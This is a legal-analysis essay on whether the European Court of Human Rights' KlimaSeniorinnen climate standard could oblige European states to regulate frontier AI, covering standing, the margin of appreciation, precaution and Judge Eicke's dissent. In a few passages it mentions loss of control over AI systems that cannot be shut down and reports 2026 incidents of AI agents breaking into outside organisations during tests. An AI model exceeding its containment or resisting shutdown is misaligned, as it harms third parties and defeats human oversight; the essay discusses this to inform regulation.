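# Applying the KlimaSeniorinnen Standard of Review to State Regulation of Frontier AI

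## The judgment, the Convention and the states they bind

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), found for the first time that a state had breached the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little against climate change. The Convention, a 1950 treaty, allows people to bring a government before the Court in Strasbourg once the courts of their own country have failed to put matters right. The judges also set out what any state party must do to protect people from a warming climate, including setting a figure for the emissions it will still allow.

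Advanced artificial intelligence may pose a danger that shares some features with climate change. Private companies create it, the harm could be irreversible, and no single state can remove it. This raises the question whether a European state owes its residents a comparable duty to regulate AI. No court has ruled on that question, and no published work appears to apply the whole climate standard to AI. Each step from emissions to AI is an argument by analogy that the Court has neither made nor endorsed.

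Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and running a help desk. Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of mass death or irreversible loss of human control caused by the development or use of AI. A group could cause mass death by using a model to make and release a pathogen, and humans would lose control of a system that nobody could any longer correct or shut down. A biased hiring program or a fatal self-driving car crash is serious but falls outside the definition.

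### The case against Switzerland

The applicants were an association whose name means Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland, and four of its members, all over 80. The association has more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. Their complaint concerned heatwaves, which raise rates of illness and death, especially among older women. One of the four had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room in August 2015, and she died while the case was before the Court.

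In November 2016 the women asked the Swiss federal government and three federal authorities to end what they regarded as unlawful omissions. They wanted emissions at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50 per cent below it by 2030, so that Switzerland would do its part in keeping global warming well below 2°C. They also asked the authorities to enforce the 20 per cent cut by 2020 that Swiss law then required. The environment department refused to consider the request because, in its view, the women were pursuing the general public interest. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in 2018, observing that women over 75 were not the only people climate change affects, and the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in May 2020. Neither court examined whether Swiss climate policy was adequate. The women then applied to Strasbourg, where the case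 went to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges and whose judgments are final.

An individual can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only as a "victim" of a breach, not on behalf of the general public. The Court made this test especially hard to pass for climate change. The person must face a high intensity of exposure to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met the test. The Court accepted that heatwaves had lowered their quality of life, but found that none had a critical medical condition that the precautions available in Switzerland could not relieve. According to the Court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, on the same day it also rejected a complaint against France by a former mayor of Grande-Synthe because he was not a victim.

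The Court allowed the association to sue. An association may bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, is dedicated to defending its members or other affected people against climate change, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. Its members need not be victims themselves. It is doubtful how far this relaxed rule extends beyond climate change. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025), a case note by a legal scholar who had filed comments in the proceedings, reports that the Court later refused to apply the rule to environmental groups in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about hazardous waste dumped in the Campania region. The Court's reason was that the rule rested on climate change as a common concern of humankind and on the need to share burdens between generations. An association concerned with AI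 would have to show that its cause is of that kind. A person suing alone would find it harder still, because the victim test requires an applicant to stand out from others, and a catastrophe on the scale at issue would threaten almost everyone alike.

The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, according to the Court's press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The Court had for decades applied that article to pollution that seriously affects people's health or the enjoyment of their homes. Switzerland had never quantified how much it could still emit, and its legislation set no targets for 2025 to 2030. It had also missed its 20 per cent reduction target for 2020, with emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaging only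 about 11 per cent below the 1990 level.

All the judges found a violation of Article 6, which guarantees access to a court. The Swiss courts had not engaged "seriously or at all" with the association's action and had never decided whether it was entitled to sue. Article 6 does not give anyone a right to a court that can order parliament to legislate, so most of the women's requests fell outside it. It did cover their complaint that the authorities were not carrying out existing climate law. Article 6 would therefore offer little in a country without an AI safety statute. If a government neglects such a statute, people whose rights under national law depend on its enforcement might have a claim to a hearing.

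Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8. He shared his colleagues' view of the dangers of climate change but objected that they had created a new right, and a new "primary duty" on states, with no basis in the Convention, and had gone beyond what a court may do in reinterpreting a treaty. Wewerinke-Singh answers that the Court showed restraint, since it did not dictate a particular emissions target. Eicke's objection would be stronger against extending the judgment to AI, where the Court would have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's temperature goal to rely on.

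The Court awarded the association 80,000 euros for its costs and left Switzerland to choose how to comply. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises compliance. *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, a page by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that this supervision remains open and that the Committee has requested a further report from Switzerland in 2026.

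### Duties to act, and room for choice

Many rights in the Convention limit what governments may do. The police, for example, may not torture a suspect or search a house without legal grounds. The Convention also imposes positive obligations, which are duties to act, including duties to protect people from harm by private parties. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a privately owned plant that treated tannery waste opened a few metres from a family's home and filled the home with fumes. The Court found that Spain had breached Article 8 because the authorities had not done enough to protect the family, even though the state did not run the plant.

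The Court has drawn a general rule for dangerous activities from cases of this sort. The state must have regulations suited to the activity and its level of risk, covering licensing, operation, security and supervision, and it must enforce them. The duty covers risks as well as past harm, provided there is evidence that the risk is serious enough. Any duty concerning frontier AI would be of this type, so a state that has never trained a model could still be held responsible for failing to regulate a company that does.

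The Court leaves governments a margin of appreciation, meaning room to choose their own measures before it will find a breach. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow complained that night flights ruined their sleep. The British government had weighed their sleep against the economic value of the flights and had capped the noise with a quota. The Grand Chamber found no breach of Article 8, although a stricter government might have stopped the flights.

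The Court decides whether a state has exceeded its margin of appreciation partly by looking at how the government reached its decision. It expects proper studies beforehand, public access to their conclusions, and a chance for those affected to be heard. It does not require complete data on every aspect of a problem before a government acts. It also accepts that authorities have limited resources, so it will not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Both points would matter for AI, where governments have to make decisions with limited evidence and few specialists.

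### Why the case turned on private life and not on the right to life

The women had also relied on Article 2, the right to life, but the Court did not decide the case under it. Article 2 applies to a risk of this sort only if the risk to life is "real and imminent", by which the judges meant a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close to the person in place and time. They thought it questionable whether the shortcomings in Swiss policy had consequences that grave. Since Article 8 plainly applied to the association's complaint, they saw no need to decide whether Article 2 did too.

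The choice of article made little difference to the content of a state's duties. The Court explained in paragraphs 536 to 538 that the principles under Article 2 are to a very large extent similar to those under Article 8, and it drew on both to define its approach. The articles differ in the threshold a claim must meet. Under Article 2, a claimant alleging catastrophic AI risk would have to show that a threat of mass death is already near and ascertainable, and experts disagree sharply about that. Article 8 covers serious effects on health, well-being and quality of life, and a sufficiently severe risk of such effects can be enough. A claim about AI would therefore be easier to bring under Article 8, though the claimant would still need more than a forecast that some specialists reject.

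### What the Court requires in climate cases

Under the KlimaSeniorinnen standard, states have a reduced margin of appreciation in committing themselves to climate protection and setting its aims, and a wide margin in choosing the means. Paragraph 550 lists five requirements for states: quantify future emissions, through a carbon budget (the total CO2 that can still be emitted for a stated chance of staying under a stated temperature) or an equivalent method; set interim targets; provide proof of compliance; update targets on the best available evidence; and act in a timely and consistent way. On causation, it is enough that reasonable steps the state neglected might have offered a "real prospect" of a better outcome or less harm. The Court does not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. Each state is responsible for its own share of the effort, whatever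 other states do.

### Who is bound, and to whom

The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. They include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Turkey; Russia ceased to be a party in September 2022. A judgment formally binds only the state that lost the case, but the Court would read Article 8 the same way in a case against another state. Wewerinke-Singh stresses that the reasoning applies to every party, including EU members.

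The EU is not a party to the Convention. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, obliges it to join, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected a draft accession agreement in 2014. Negotiators agreed on a revised text in 2023, but the EU has still not joined. All 27 member states are parties, so a complaint about weak AI rules in the EU would have to be brought against one or more of them.

Most frontier AI companies are based in the United States and China, neither of which is a party to the Convention. The best-known exceptions are Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. The Convention could therefore govern only a small part of frontier development at its source, which is one reason the question of a state's share matters so much for AI.

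Even a state that is bound owes its duties mainly to people on its own territory. The Court confirmed this on the day of the Swiss judgment, in a case brought by six young people from Portugal against Portugal and 32 other states. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *The Court has declared inadmissible the applications lodged against Portugal* (2024), the judges accepted that states ultimately control the activities on their territory that produce emissions, that those emissions have a certain causal link to harm abroad, and that climate change is an existential problem for humankind. They nonetheless held unanimously that this gave the applicants no claim against a state in which they did not live.

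The recognised exceptions to the territorial rule are narrow. They mostly concern a state that controls an area abroad, usually through its army, or whose agents hold power over a particular person, such as a prisoner. The applicants proposed a broader test, under which a state would answer to anyone whose Convention interests it controlled. The Court replied that people practically anywhere could then invoke the Convention against any party to it, and that this "would turn the Convention into a global climate-change treaty". The claim against Portugal, where the applicants did live, failed because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. Armando Rocha, writing on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, concedes that the refusal to look beyond borders is dismaying at first glance, but considers it predictable from the earlier case law.

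Under this rule, a resident of Lisbon could not hold the United Kingdom to account in Strasbourg for an AI model that a company trains in London. She could complain only about what Portugal had failed to do, and only after trying the Portuguese courts. The judges also pointed out that emissions come from ordinary activities such as transport, housing and farming, which no list of dangerous installations would capture. That reasoning fits AI less well, because developers train frontier models in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a duty attached to those sites would have clearer limits. But the Court's main worry was the number of potential claimants, and an AI catastrophe could harm just as many people, just as widely scattered, so the Court would probably keep to the territorial rule.

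The rule limits who can sue more than who benefits. Only British residents could go to Strasbourg to demand that the United Kingdom supervise a laboratory in London, but effective supervision would also protect people in Lisbon. For a state with no frontier developer, the duty could apply only to what it controls, such as data centres on its soil, the sale and use of foreign models, and emergency preparations.

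## Why climate change got its own standard, and whether AI meets the conditions

In paragraph 422 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights held that "directly transposing" its environmental case law to climate change would be neither adequate nor appropriate. It reasoned that climate change differs fundamentally from the problems in its earlier cases, such as factory pollution and airport noise. Anyone extending the climate standard to AI must therefore show that AI departs from ordinary pollution in similar ways. If it does not, the older rules apply, and they leave governments more freedom.

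### How climate change differs from a polluting factory

An ordinary pollution case concerns a particular source, such as the tannery waste plant in *López Ostra*. The judges can identify the people who live close enough to be harmed, and they can usually trace the harm to the source. They can also see what the authorities might have done, whether by writing stricter rules or by enforcing existing ones.

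Climate change results from greenhouse gases that come from countless sources, and the harm depends on the worldwide total. Carbon dioxide, the main one, is not toxic at ordinary concentrations. It injures people through a long chain of effects. The gas builds up and warms the planet, and the resulting extreme weather brings fires, floods and heat deaths at times and places that are hard to predict. Because so much of ordinary life produces these gases, a government has to change policy in many sectors together and ask individuals to bear part of the burden.

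The Court gave separate weight to future generations. A state owes its Convention duties to people alive now, but people born later will bear a growing share of the damage and have no say in today's decisions. The judges saw a serious risk that short-term interests would prevail over sustainable policy, and counted this as an added reason for courts to review government action. They also accepted that democratic institutions must weigh the short-term conflicts in climate policy, while courts supervise.

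These features largely explain the form of the climate standard. If one chimney causes harm, a court can ask why nobody fitted a filter. Climate harm comes from a whole economy, so the court has to ask whether the state has an overall plan, and it cannot judge a plan for total emissions that contains no figures.

### Where AI resembles climate change and where it does not

Irreversibility is the condition AI meets most clearly. Nobody can undo mass death, and the definition of catastrophic AI risk includes permanent loss of control. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that AI leaves less room for error than climate change does. They reason that people who had lost control of a hostile system could not correct their mistake, so humanity may get only one attempt.

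Climate damage accumulates gradually, so a state that narrowly misses its target makes it a little worse. A loss of control over AI might happen suddenly or never, so it would be much harder to say what harm a small regulatory failure had done.

The effects of an AI catastrophe would cross borders as easily as carbon dioxide does. An engineered pathogen released in one country would spread to others, and a system that nobody could shut down would not be confined to the country that built it. Future generations would suffer too, but the comparison with climate change is weaker here. The Court was worried that people now alive would benefit from burning fossil fuels and leave the harm to people who cannot vote. Those who warn about AI mostly expect the danger within the lifetime of today's voters, who can vote to protect themselves. The Court's concern about short-term interests still partly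 applies, since a government may hesitate to restrain a profitable industry to prevent a danger that may never materialise.

AI differs most from climate change in the sources of its risk. Frontier models come from a few companies and a few large sites, so a state can supervise their development without changing how its population heats its homes. Some protective measures extend beyond these companies, such as preparing hospitals for an engineered epidemic or securing power grids against AI-assisted hacking, but they are far narrower than rebuilding an economy without fossil fuels.

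The concentration may not last. Druzin and colleagues point out that AI is code, that anyone with enough computing power can run it, and that barriers to entry are falling fast. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter the model. A regulator could then no longer control the danger at its source. The comparison with climate change becomes stronger as dangerous capabilities spread in this way.

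The chain of effects also differs. Scientists have studied each step of the long path from car exhaust to a death in a heatwave, but the path from a training run to a catastrophe includes steps that nobody has observed. A model would have to acquire a dangerous ability, a person would have to misuse it or the model would have to act against its developer's wishes, and the defences would have to fail. AI thus shares the features that make climate change grave but lacks several of those that make it hard to regulate.

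### The facts the Court took as established

The Court was able to treat the danger of climate change as settled. In paragraph 436 it proceeded on the basis that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" of several facts:

- Human activity is changing the climate, and this poses a serious current and future threat to Convention rights.
- States know this and are capable of taking effective measures.
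- The risks will be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and if governments act urgently.
- Current efforts worldwide are not enough to keep to that limit.

For these facts the Court relied above all on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of independent experts that governments set up to assess the science. The judges' reasons for trusting it included its rigorous method, the way it chooses literature, and its procedures for reviewing reports and correcting errors. Neither Switzerland nor any intervening government disputed the IPCC's findings, which also matched what states had accepted in climate treaties. The Swiss environment office had regularly issued its own warnings.

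The Court did not demand certainty on every point. It saw no reason to doubt the evidence of a link between human-caused climate change and deaths from heat, although the IPCC had only "medium confidence" that the former increases the latter. The Court's general standard of proof is "beyond reasonable doubt", but strong and consistent inferences can satisfy that standard, and the Court applies it flexibly when only the government holds the relevant information. With AI, companies often hold the information. A claimant could argue that a state which never required companies to disclose their test results should not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. The Court has not decided that point.

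An applicant would struggle to prove equivalent facts about AI. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate but concede there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers in language technology thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey could show a court that the concern is respectable, but not how likely the catastrophe is, and most respondents did not share the view.

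The closest counterpart to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts write it with the backing of some thirty governments and international bodies, and its second edition appeared in 2026. It gives judges a common account of the evidence, which they would otherwise have to assemble from rival expert witnesses. But the experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and the report records that disagreement without resolving it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to contest the contents later. They do not approve the AI report in this way, so a government defending itself in Strasbourg would be freer to dispute it.

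It is easier to show that states know about the danger. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More concrete evidence followed in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from the American developer OpenAI had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

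After those reports, a European government could hardly claim not to know that developers sometimes fail to contain the systems they are testing. But neither incident came close to mass death, and experts dispute whether a break-in could lead to a catastrophe. A claimant would do better to ask the Court to accept only that the most capable models can cause serious harm outside their developers' control, that governments know this, and that supervision can reduce the risk. The Court could accept these facts without deciding whether AI might end human life.

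### Whether precaution can make up for missing consensus

Druzin and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is a reason to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. They argue that the principle has become a general principle of international law, and that nothing prevents its use for AI because it has already spread beyond the environment into public health, chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. In their view, the principle and the human right to life, read together, would oblige states to regulate AI's existential risk now.

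The legal status of the precautionary principle is less secure than the argument needs, as the article's footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. The WTO's Appellate Body had observed in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gives the argument some support, because the judges saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but it concerned seabed mining, which is an environmental matter.

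A more serious difficulty is the kind of uncertainty involved. The paper distinguishes risks that scientists agree exist, risks they accept as possible but whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence they dispute. It places the existential threat from AI in the last group. Under the Rio formula, governments should not wait for full certainty before acting on "threats", but the formula gives less guidance when the dispute is over whether there is a threat at all. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that precaution can then forbid every option, including inaction, because each carries some conceivable danger. Strict limits on AI might delay medical discoveries, for example, and the precautionary principle alone gives governments no way to weigh that loss.

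In the cases where the European Court of Human Rights has relied on precaution, the danger itself was not in doubt. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the applicants lived near a gold mine that used sodium cyanide. They could not prove that the mine had caused one person's asthma, but the Court found that the serious risk to health was enough to give the state a duty to act. The cause of the asthma was uncertain, but nobody doubted that cyanide is poisonous. For AI, the precautionary argument is strongest where the hazard has already appeared, as with agents that break into other people's computer systems. It becomes weaker the closer the claimed harm comes to human extinction.

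### Cannavacciuolo and the limits of the climate reasoning

The Court had a chance to extend its climate approach in January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*. From the late 1980s, private operators, many of them tied to organised crime, dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in a part of Campania known as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), where about 2.9 million people live. *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) reports that the judges unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life.

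In *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let the environmental associations sue, which shows how narrowly it drew the climate exception. The headnote describes the relaxed rules as limited to the climate-change context. The judges found no other "special considerations" that would help the associations and did not explain what such considerations might look like.

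Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. On the merits, the Court stressed that the pollution had no single, identified source and was particularly complex and widespread, which were among the features that had set climate change apart. Judge Serghides argued in a separate opinion that the associations should have had standing because the Campania pollution also raised questions of burden-sharing between generations and harmed the vulnerable most. Judge Krenc called for a uniform approach to climate change and pollution, although he agreed with the result because individuals had been able to bring the case themselves. Sommardal (2025), in *A Landmark Judgment*, adds that many of the Court's reasons for admitting associations in the Swiss case came from general environmental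 law, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice.

These criticisms may be right, but the outcome weakens an AI claim that rests on resemblance to climate change. If large-scale pollution with diffuse sources and long-lasting effects is not similar enough, an association worried about AI cannot expect to succeed by listing shared features.

The judgment helps on the meaning of risk. The Court took its test for a "real and imminent" risk to life from the Swiss case. It found that the residents met the test because they had lived for years in places the state itself had identified as polluted. They did not have to prove that the waste had caused a particular illness. The Court reasoned that scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on one person "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role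 in Environmental Matters*, notes the Court's explanation that a state could otherwise escape its duty by denying that the problem existed.

An applicant could quote that passage in a case about AI, but it would not be enough on its own. The Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and parliamentary inquiries had noted rising cancer rates as early as 1996. The uncertainty was about who would fall ill and from what. Judge Eicke had already complained in the Swiss case that the majority was diluting the requirement of imminence, and a claim about a future AI catastrophe would require the Court to dilute it much further.

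The list of duties may be the part of the Italian judgment most useful for AI. Italy had to assess the pollution comprehensively, manage the risks it found, investigate the effects on health, combat the illegal dumping and inform the people affected. According to Heri, the Court treated assessment as the state's primary obligation. None of these duties requires a numerical target. Applied to AI, they would require a government to find out what the most capable models can do and to act on the results. A state that could neither test models nor make developers hand over their own tests would fail the duty to assess.

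The Court left Italy to choose its means, but it examined each part of the authorities' work and found it slow and fragmented. It then used a pilot judgment, a procedure for problems that affect many people, and gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring body and a public information platform. In the Swiss case it had declined to prescribe any measures. A state can therefore face close scrutiny under the Court's general case law, without the special climate rules.

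### Regulating AI laboratories as a dangerous activity

The alternative to the climate standard is the general duty to regulate dangerous activities, which the Court restated in paragraph 538 of KlimaSeniorinnen. Under that duty, the state's rules must cover the activity's licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger.

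This duty suits a handful of AI laboratories well. Licensing could require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Security would include protecting the weights from theft. Operation would cover the conditions under which a company tests an agent that can hack, and the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests. Supervision would require inspectors with the knowledge and legal power to check. The state must also give people access to essential information about risks to their health and lives, which might mean publishing the main results of safety tests.

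In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), which concerned liquefied natural gas terminals in a Welsh harbour, the Court accepted that Article 8 covered residents who feared an accident that had not happened. Such cases depend on whether the authorities can predict and evaluate an activity's harmful effects in advance. The Court found no breach because the British authorities had studied the risks and regulated the terminals.

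That outcome shows the main weakness of the route. Under the ordinary rules, states have a wide margin of appreciation in environmental matters, over aims as well as means. A government that commissioned serious studies, consulted the public and adopted a modest licensing scheme would probably comply, even if independent experts thought the scheme far too weak. Nobody could require it to state how much risk it would accept. In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a case about a nuclear power station, the Court said that how best to regulate nuclear power was a policy decision for each state, and a government would certainly cite that statement in a case about AI.

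Rare but catastrophic accidents have also been difficult to litigate. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. They lost because they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, rejected a complaint by 19 people about French nuclear testing in the Pacific. It required an arguable and detailed claim that damage was probable enough, and not too remote, to amount to a violation, and it found their scientific reports unpersuasive. Nobody disputed the physics of the hazard in these cases. A person who fears an AI catastrophe would have weaker evidence and could not point to living near a particular source of danger.

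Which route fits better depends on the state. For the United Kingdom or France, where frontier developers operate, the dangerous-activities duty is the firmer basis, because it needs no new doctrine and the activity takes place on the state's own territory. Even under a wide margin of appreciation, such a state would find it hard to defend having no binding safety rules for frontier development. A state that hosts no developer has little to license, so its residents would have to rely on something closer to the climate reasoning, in which each state owes a share of protection against a danger that mostly arises elsewhere.

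### Judge Eicke's objections and the replies

Eicke's dissent matters more for AI than for climate change, because several of his objections concern the limits of what the Court can do with any large and technical problem. He argued first that the Court may adapt the Convention to present conditions, but that its own case law prevents it from deriving a right the text did not originally include, especially if the omission was deliberate. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had repeatedly proposed a protocol on a healthy environment, and the member states had not agreed to one, so he saw the omission as a choice that the judges had overridden.

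The Council of Europe has treated AI differently. In May 2024, its member states and others adopted a binding Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. The treaty is not decisive for either side. A government could argue, following Eicke's reasoning, that states considered AI and chose general principles, but the treaty can also be read as evidence that they accept a link between AI and human rights.

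Eicke thought the Court was ill-equipped to judge whether a state's targets reflect the best available evidence. He noted that Switzerland's latest report to the United Nations climate bodies ran to 297 pages and that the previous one needed 21 specialist reviewers. The Court has no such staff. The difficulty would be greater for AI, where much of the evidence is confidential and the methods of testing are still disputed.

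Eicke also warned that the law under review is often out of date by the time the Court rules. The Swiss women waited more than seven years between their first request and the judgment. Over a similar period, AI has gone from systems that could barely write a coherent page to agents that break into companies. In an AI case that took as long, judges would be assessing rules for obsolete technology. Eicke feared that litigation would distract governments from tackling climate change, and that the judgment would give false hope that courts could provide the answer.

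The Court's majority had already answered part of this. It acknowledged that courts cannot replace legislatures, but held that democracy is more than the will of most voters and that a policy affecting individuals' Convention rights is also a matter of law. It added that the Court would risk obstructing reform if it never developed its interpretation of the Convention.

Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, has since defended the approach in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), without naming Eicke. He observes that three other international courts issued advisory opinions on climate change soon afterwards and largely converged on what states must do. Some critics find it odd that an association can sue for members who could not sue themselves, but Pavli replies that legal systems often create collective remedies for widely spread harm, for instance in competition, consumer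 and data protection law. He shares Eicke's concern that Strasbourg would have to be the first court to hear complex scientific disputes if national courts do not admit associations, and he urges states to open their own courts to them.

The reply based on international agreement is strong for climate change but unavailable for AI, because no international court has defined what states owe their people regarding AI risk. Pavli also justifies the new rules by the scale of a "planetary crisis" that governments acknowledge, but governments have not acknowledged an AI crisis in comparable terms.

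Eicke voted to find a breach of the right of access to a court, and said that the majority could "at a push" have also found a procedural breach of Article 8. That would have covered people's access to a court and to the information they need to take part in making policy and to make sure the authorities enforce it. A procedural claim would be the easiest kind to bring to Strasbourg over AI, because the judges would not need to decide how dangerous AI is. Residents could demand that a government consult them before it sets the rules, disclose what it knows about the models it supervises, and let a court check whether it applies the rules.

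## The reduced margin: how far states may choose their own safety goals

The European Court of Human Rights normally gives governments a wide margin of appreciation in environmental matters because it reasons that national authorities answer to voters and know local needs better than an international court does. It gives their decisions special weight on matters of general policy about which people in a democracy may reasonably disagree. AI policy is such a matter, so a government sued over it would start with the same wide margin, and the claimant would have to show that the Court's reasons for narrowing that margin on climate change also hold for AI.

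### What the Court held about aims

The Court gave those reasons in paragraphs 542 and 543 of KlimaSeniorinnen. In paragraph 542 it held that climate protection should "carry considerable weight in the weighing-up of any competing considerations". It relied on evidence of how climate change affects Convention rights, and on the urgency and severity of the threat, including the risk of irreversible damage. It also noted that scientists, politicians and judges had all recognised the link with human rights. It added that emissions do harm across borders, and that states had a "generally inadequate track record" on the problem.

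In paragraph 543, the Court held that states have a reduced margin, meaning less freedom to decide for themselves, in their commitment to fighting climate change and the aims they set. Its reasons were the gravity of the threat, the "general consensus as to the stakes" and the states' "accepted commitments to achieve carbon neutrality". States keep a wide margin in choosing means, such as a fuel tax or a subsidy for heat pumps.

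The Court applied this strictly to Switzerland. Swiss law had required a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2020, but in August 2009 the Swiss government had itself found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40 per cent by that date. The target was therefore too low by the government's own evidence, and Switzerland also failed to meet it. In June 2021 voters rejected a bill that would have set a target for 2030, and the government argued that they had objected to the means and not the goal. The Court answered that the law had a gap after 2020, however a country organises its lawmaking, so the referendum did not excuse the lack of a target.

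The Court expects states to reach net neutrality, in principle within three decades, but still lets each state define its own path. It adds in paragraph 547 that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals "cannot of themselves suffice" as the test of whether an individual state has complied.

Stoyanova (2025) argues in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* that the distinction between aims and means requires a state to make some commitment but leaves it many options for fulfilling it. She considers the line unstable because anyone can describe the same measure more or less abstractly, and an abstract description makes it look like an aim. Mandatory testing of AI models, for instance, is a means of preventing a catastrophe, but a claimant could present it as an aim that the state must pursue through inspections and fines. She also points out that the Court asks whether the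 authorities "have had due regard" to the need for targets. That is partly a review of what they considered, which a government can pass more easily than a review of whether its targets are good enough.

### The reasoning as an argument

One can set out the Court's reasoning in steps:

- The threat is grave and may become irreversible.
- There is a general consensus about what is at stake.
- States have accepted a common commitment, which is carbon neutrality.
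- States therefore have less freedom than usual in setting their aims.

The Court did not say whether it would have reached the same conclusion if one of these premises had been missing. This matters for AI because the evidence for the premises is uneven. The premises also support different parts of the conclusion. If a threat is grave and governments widely recognise it, a court has good reason to rule out inaction, but it still does not know how much protection is enough. For climate change, the judges could take the answer from the commitment to carbon neutrality, because states had agreed on a result and roughly on a date. A claimant in an AI case would need evidence that governments recognise the threat and, separately, that they have agreed how far to reduce it.

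### Gravity, and who has recognised it

Catastrophic AI risk is grave and irreversible by definition, so a government would dispute how real the risk is rather than how bad the outcome would be. Gravity alone was not enough in paragraph 542, where the Court also relied on effects that people already suffer and on recognition by other judges. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court had held that a weak climate target breached the Convention, and in 2021 the German Constitutional Court had found part of Germany's climate law unconstitutional. No court has made a comparable ruling on catastrophic AI risk.

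The Court's remark about an inadequate track record is also harder to apply to AI. Governments have known about climate change for decades and signed the first climate treaty in 1992. They first held a summit on frontier AI safety in 2023. A claimant could answer that, because AI develops much faster, three years of mostly voluntary measures is already a long delay, but the judges would have no equivalent of the IPCC's warning about a "rapidly closing window" to cite.

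A claimant would do better to rely on specific dangers than on the risk of extinction, both to establish the facts and to show the gravity of the threat. Governments have already named cyberattacks and biological weapons as particular concerns.

### What governments have agreed about AI

In paragraph 456 the Court explained that the consensus it had in mind was above all the one found in international arrangements that states had joined voluntarily, and in the commitments they had made under them, such as those in the Paris Agreement. Every member state of the Council of Europe is a party to that agreement.

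The best evidence of consensus on AI is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted with the EU. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, through misuse or problems of control. That comes close to the definition of catastrophic AI risk. Ten Council of Europe members took part in their own name. If the EU's participation counts for all its members, 31 of the 46 states bound by the Convention supported the declaration.

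The declaration is much weaker evidence of a commitment. It is a political statement and creates no legal duties. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They added that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They did not agree on how much risk would be too much.

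The Bletchley Declaration could still be useful in Strasbourg even though it has no legal force. In KlimaSeniorinnen the Court cited the Glasgow Climate Pact and the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, which are conference decisions, not treaties. But governments had adopted both to carry out climate treaties that already bound them, whereas the declaration does not implement any treaty.

Governments came closest to naming a level of protection at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. More than two dozen agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, would be severe unless reduced. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own thresholds. The governments had planned to discuss proposals around the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds. The United Kingdom and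 the United States did not sign it.

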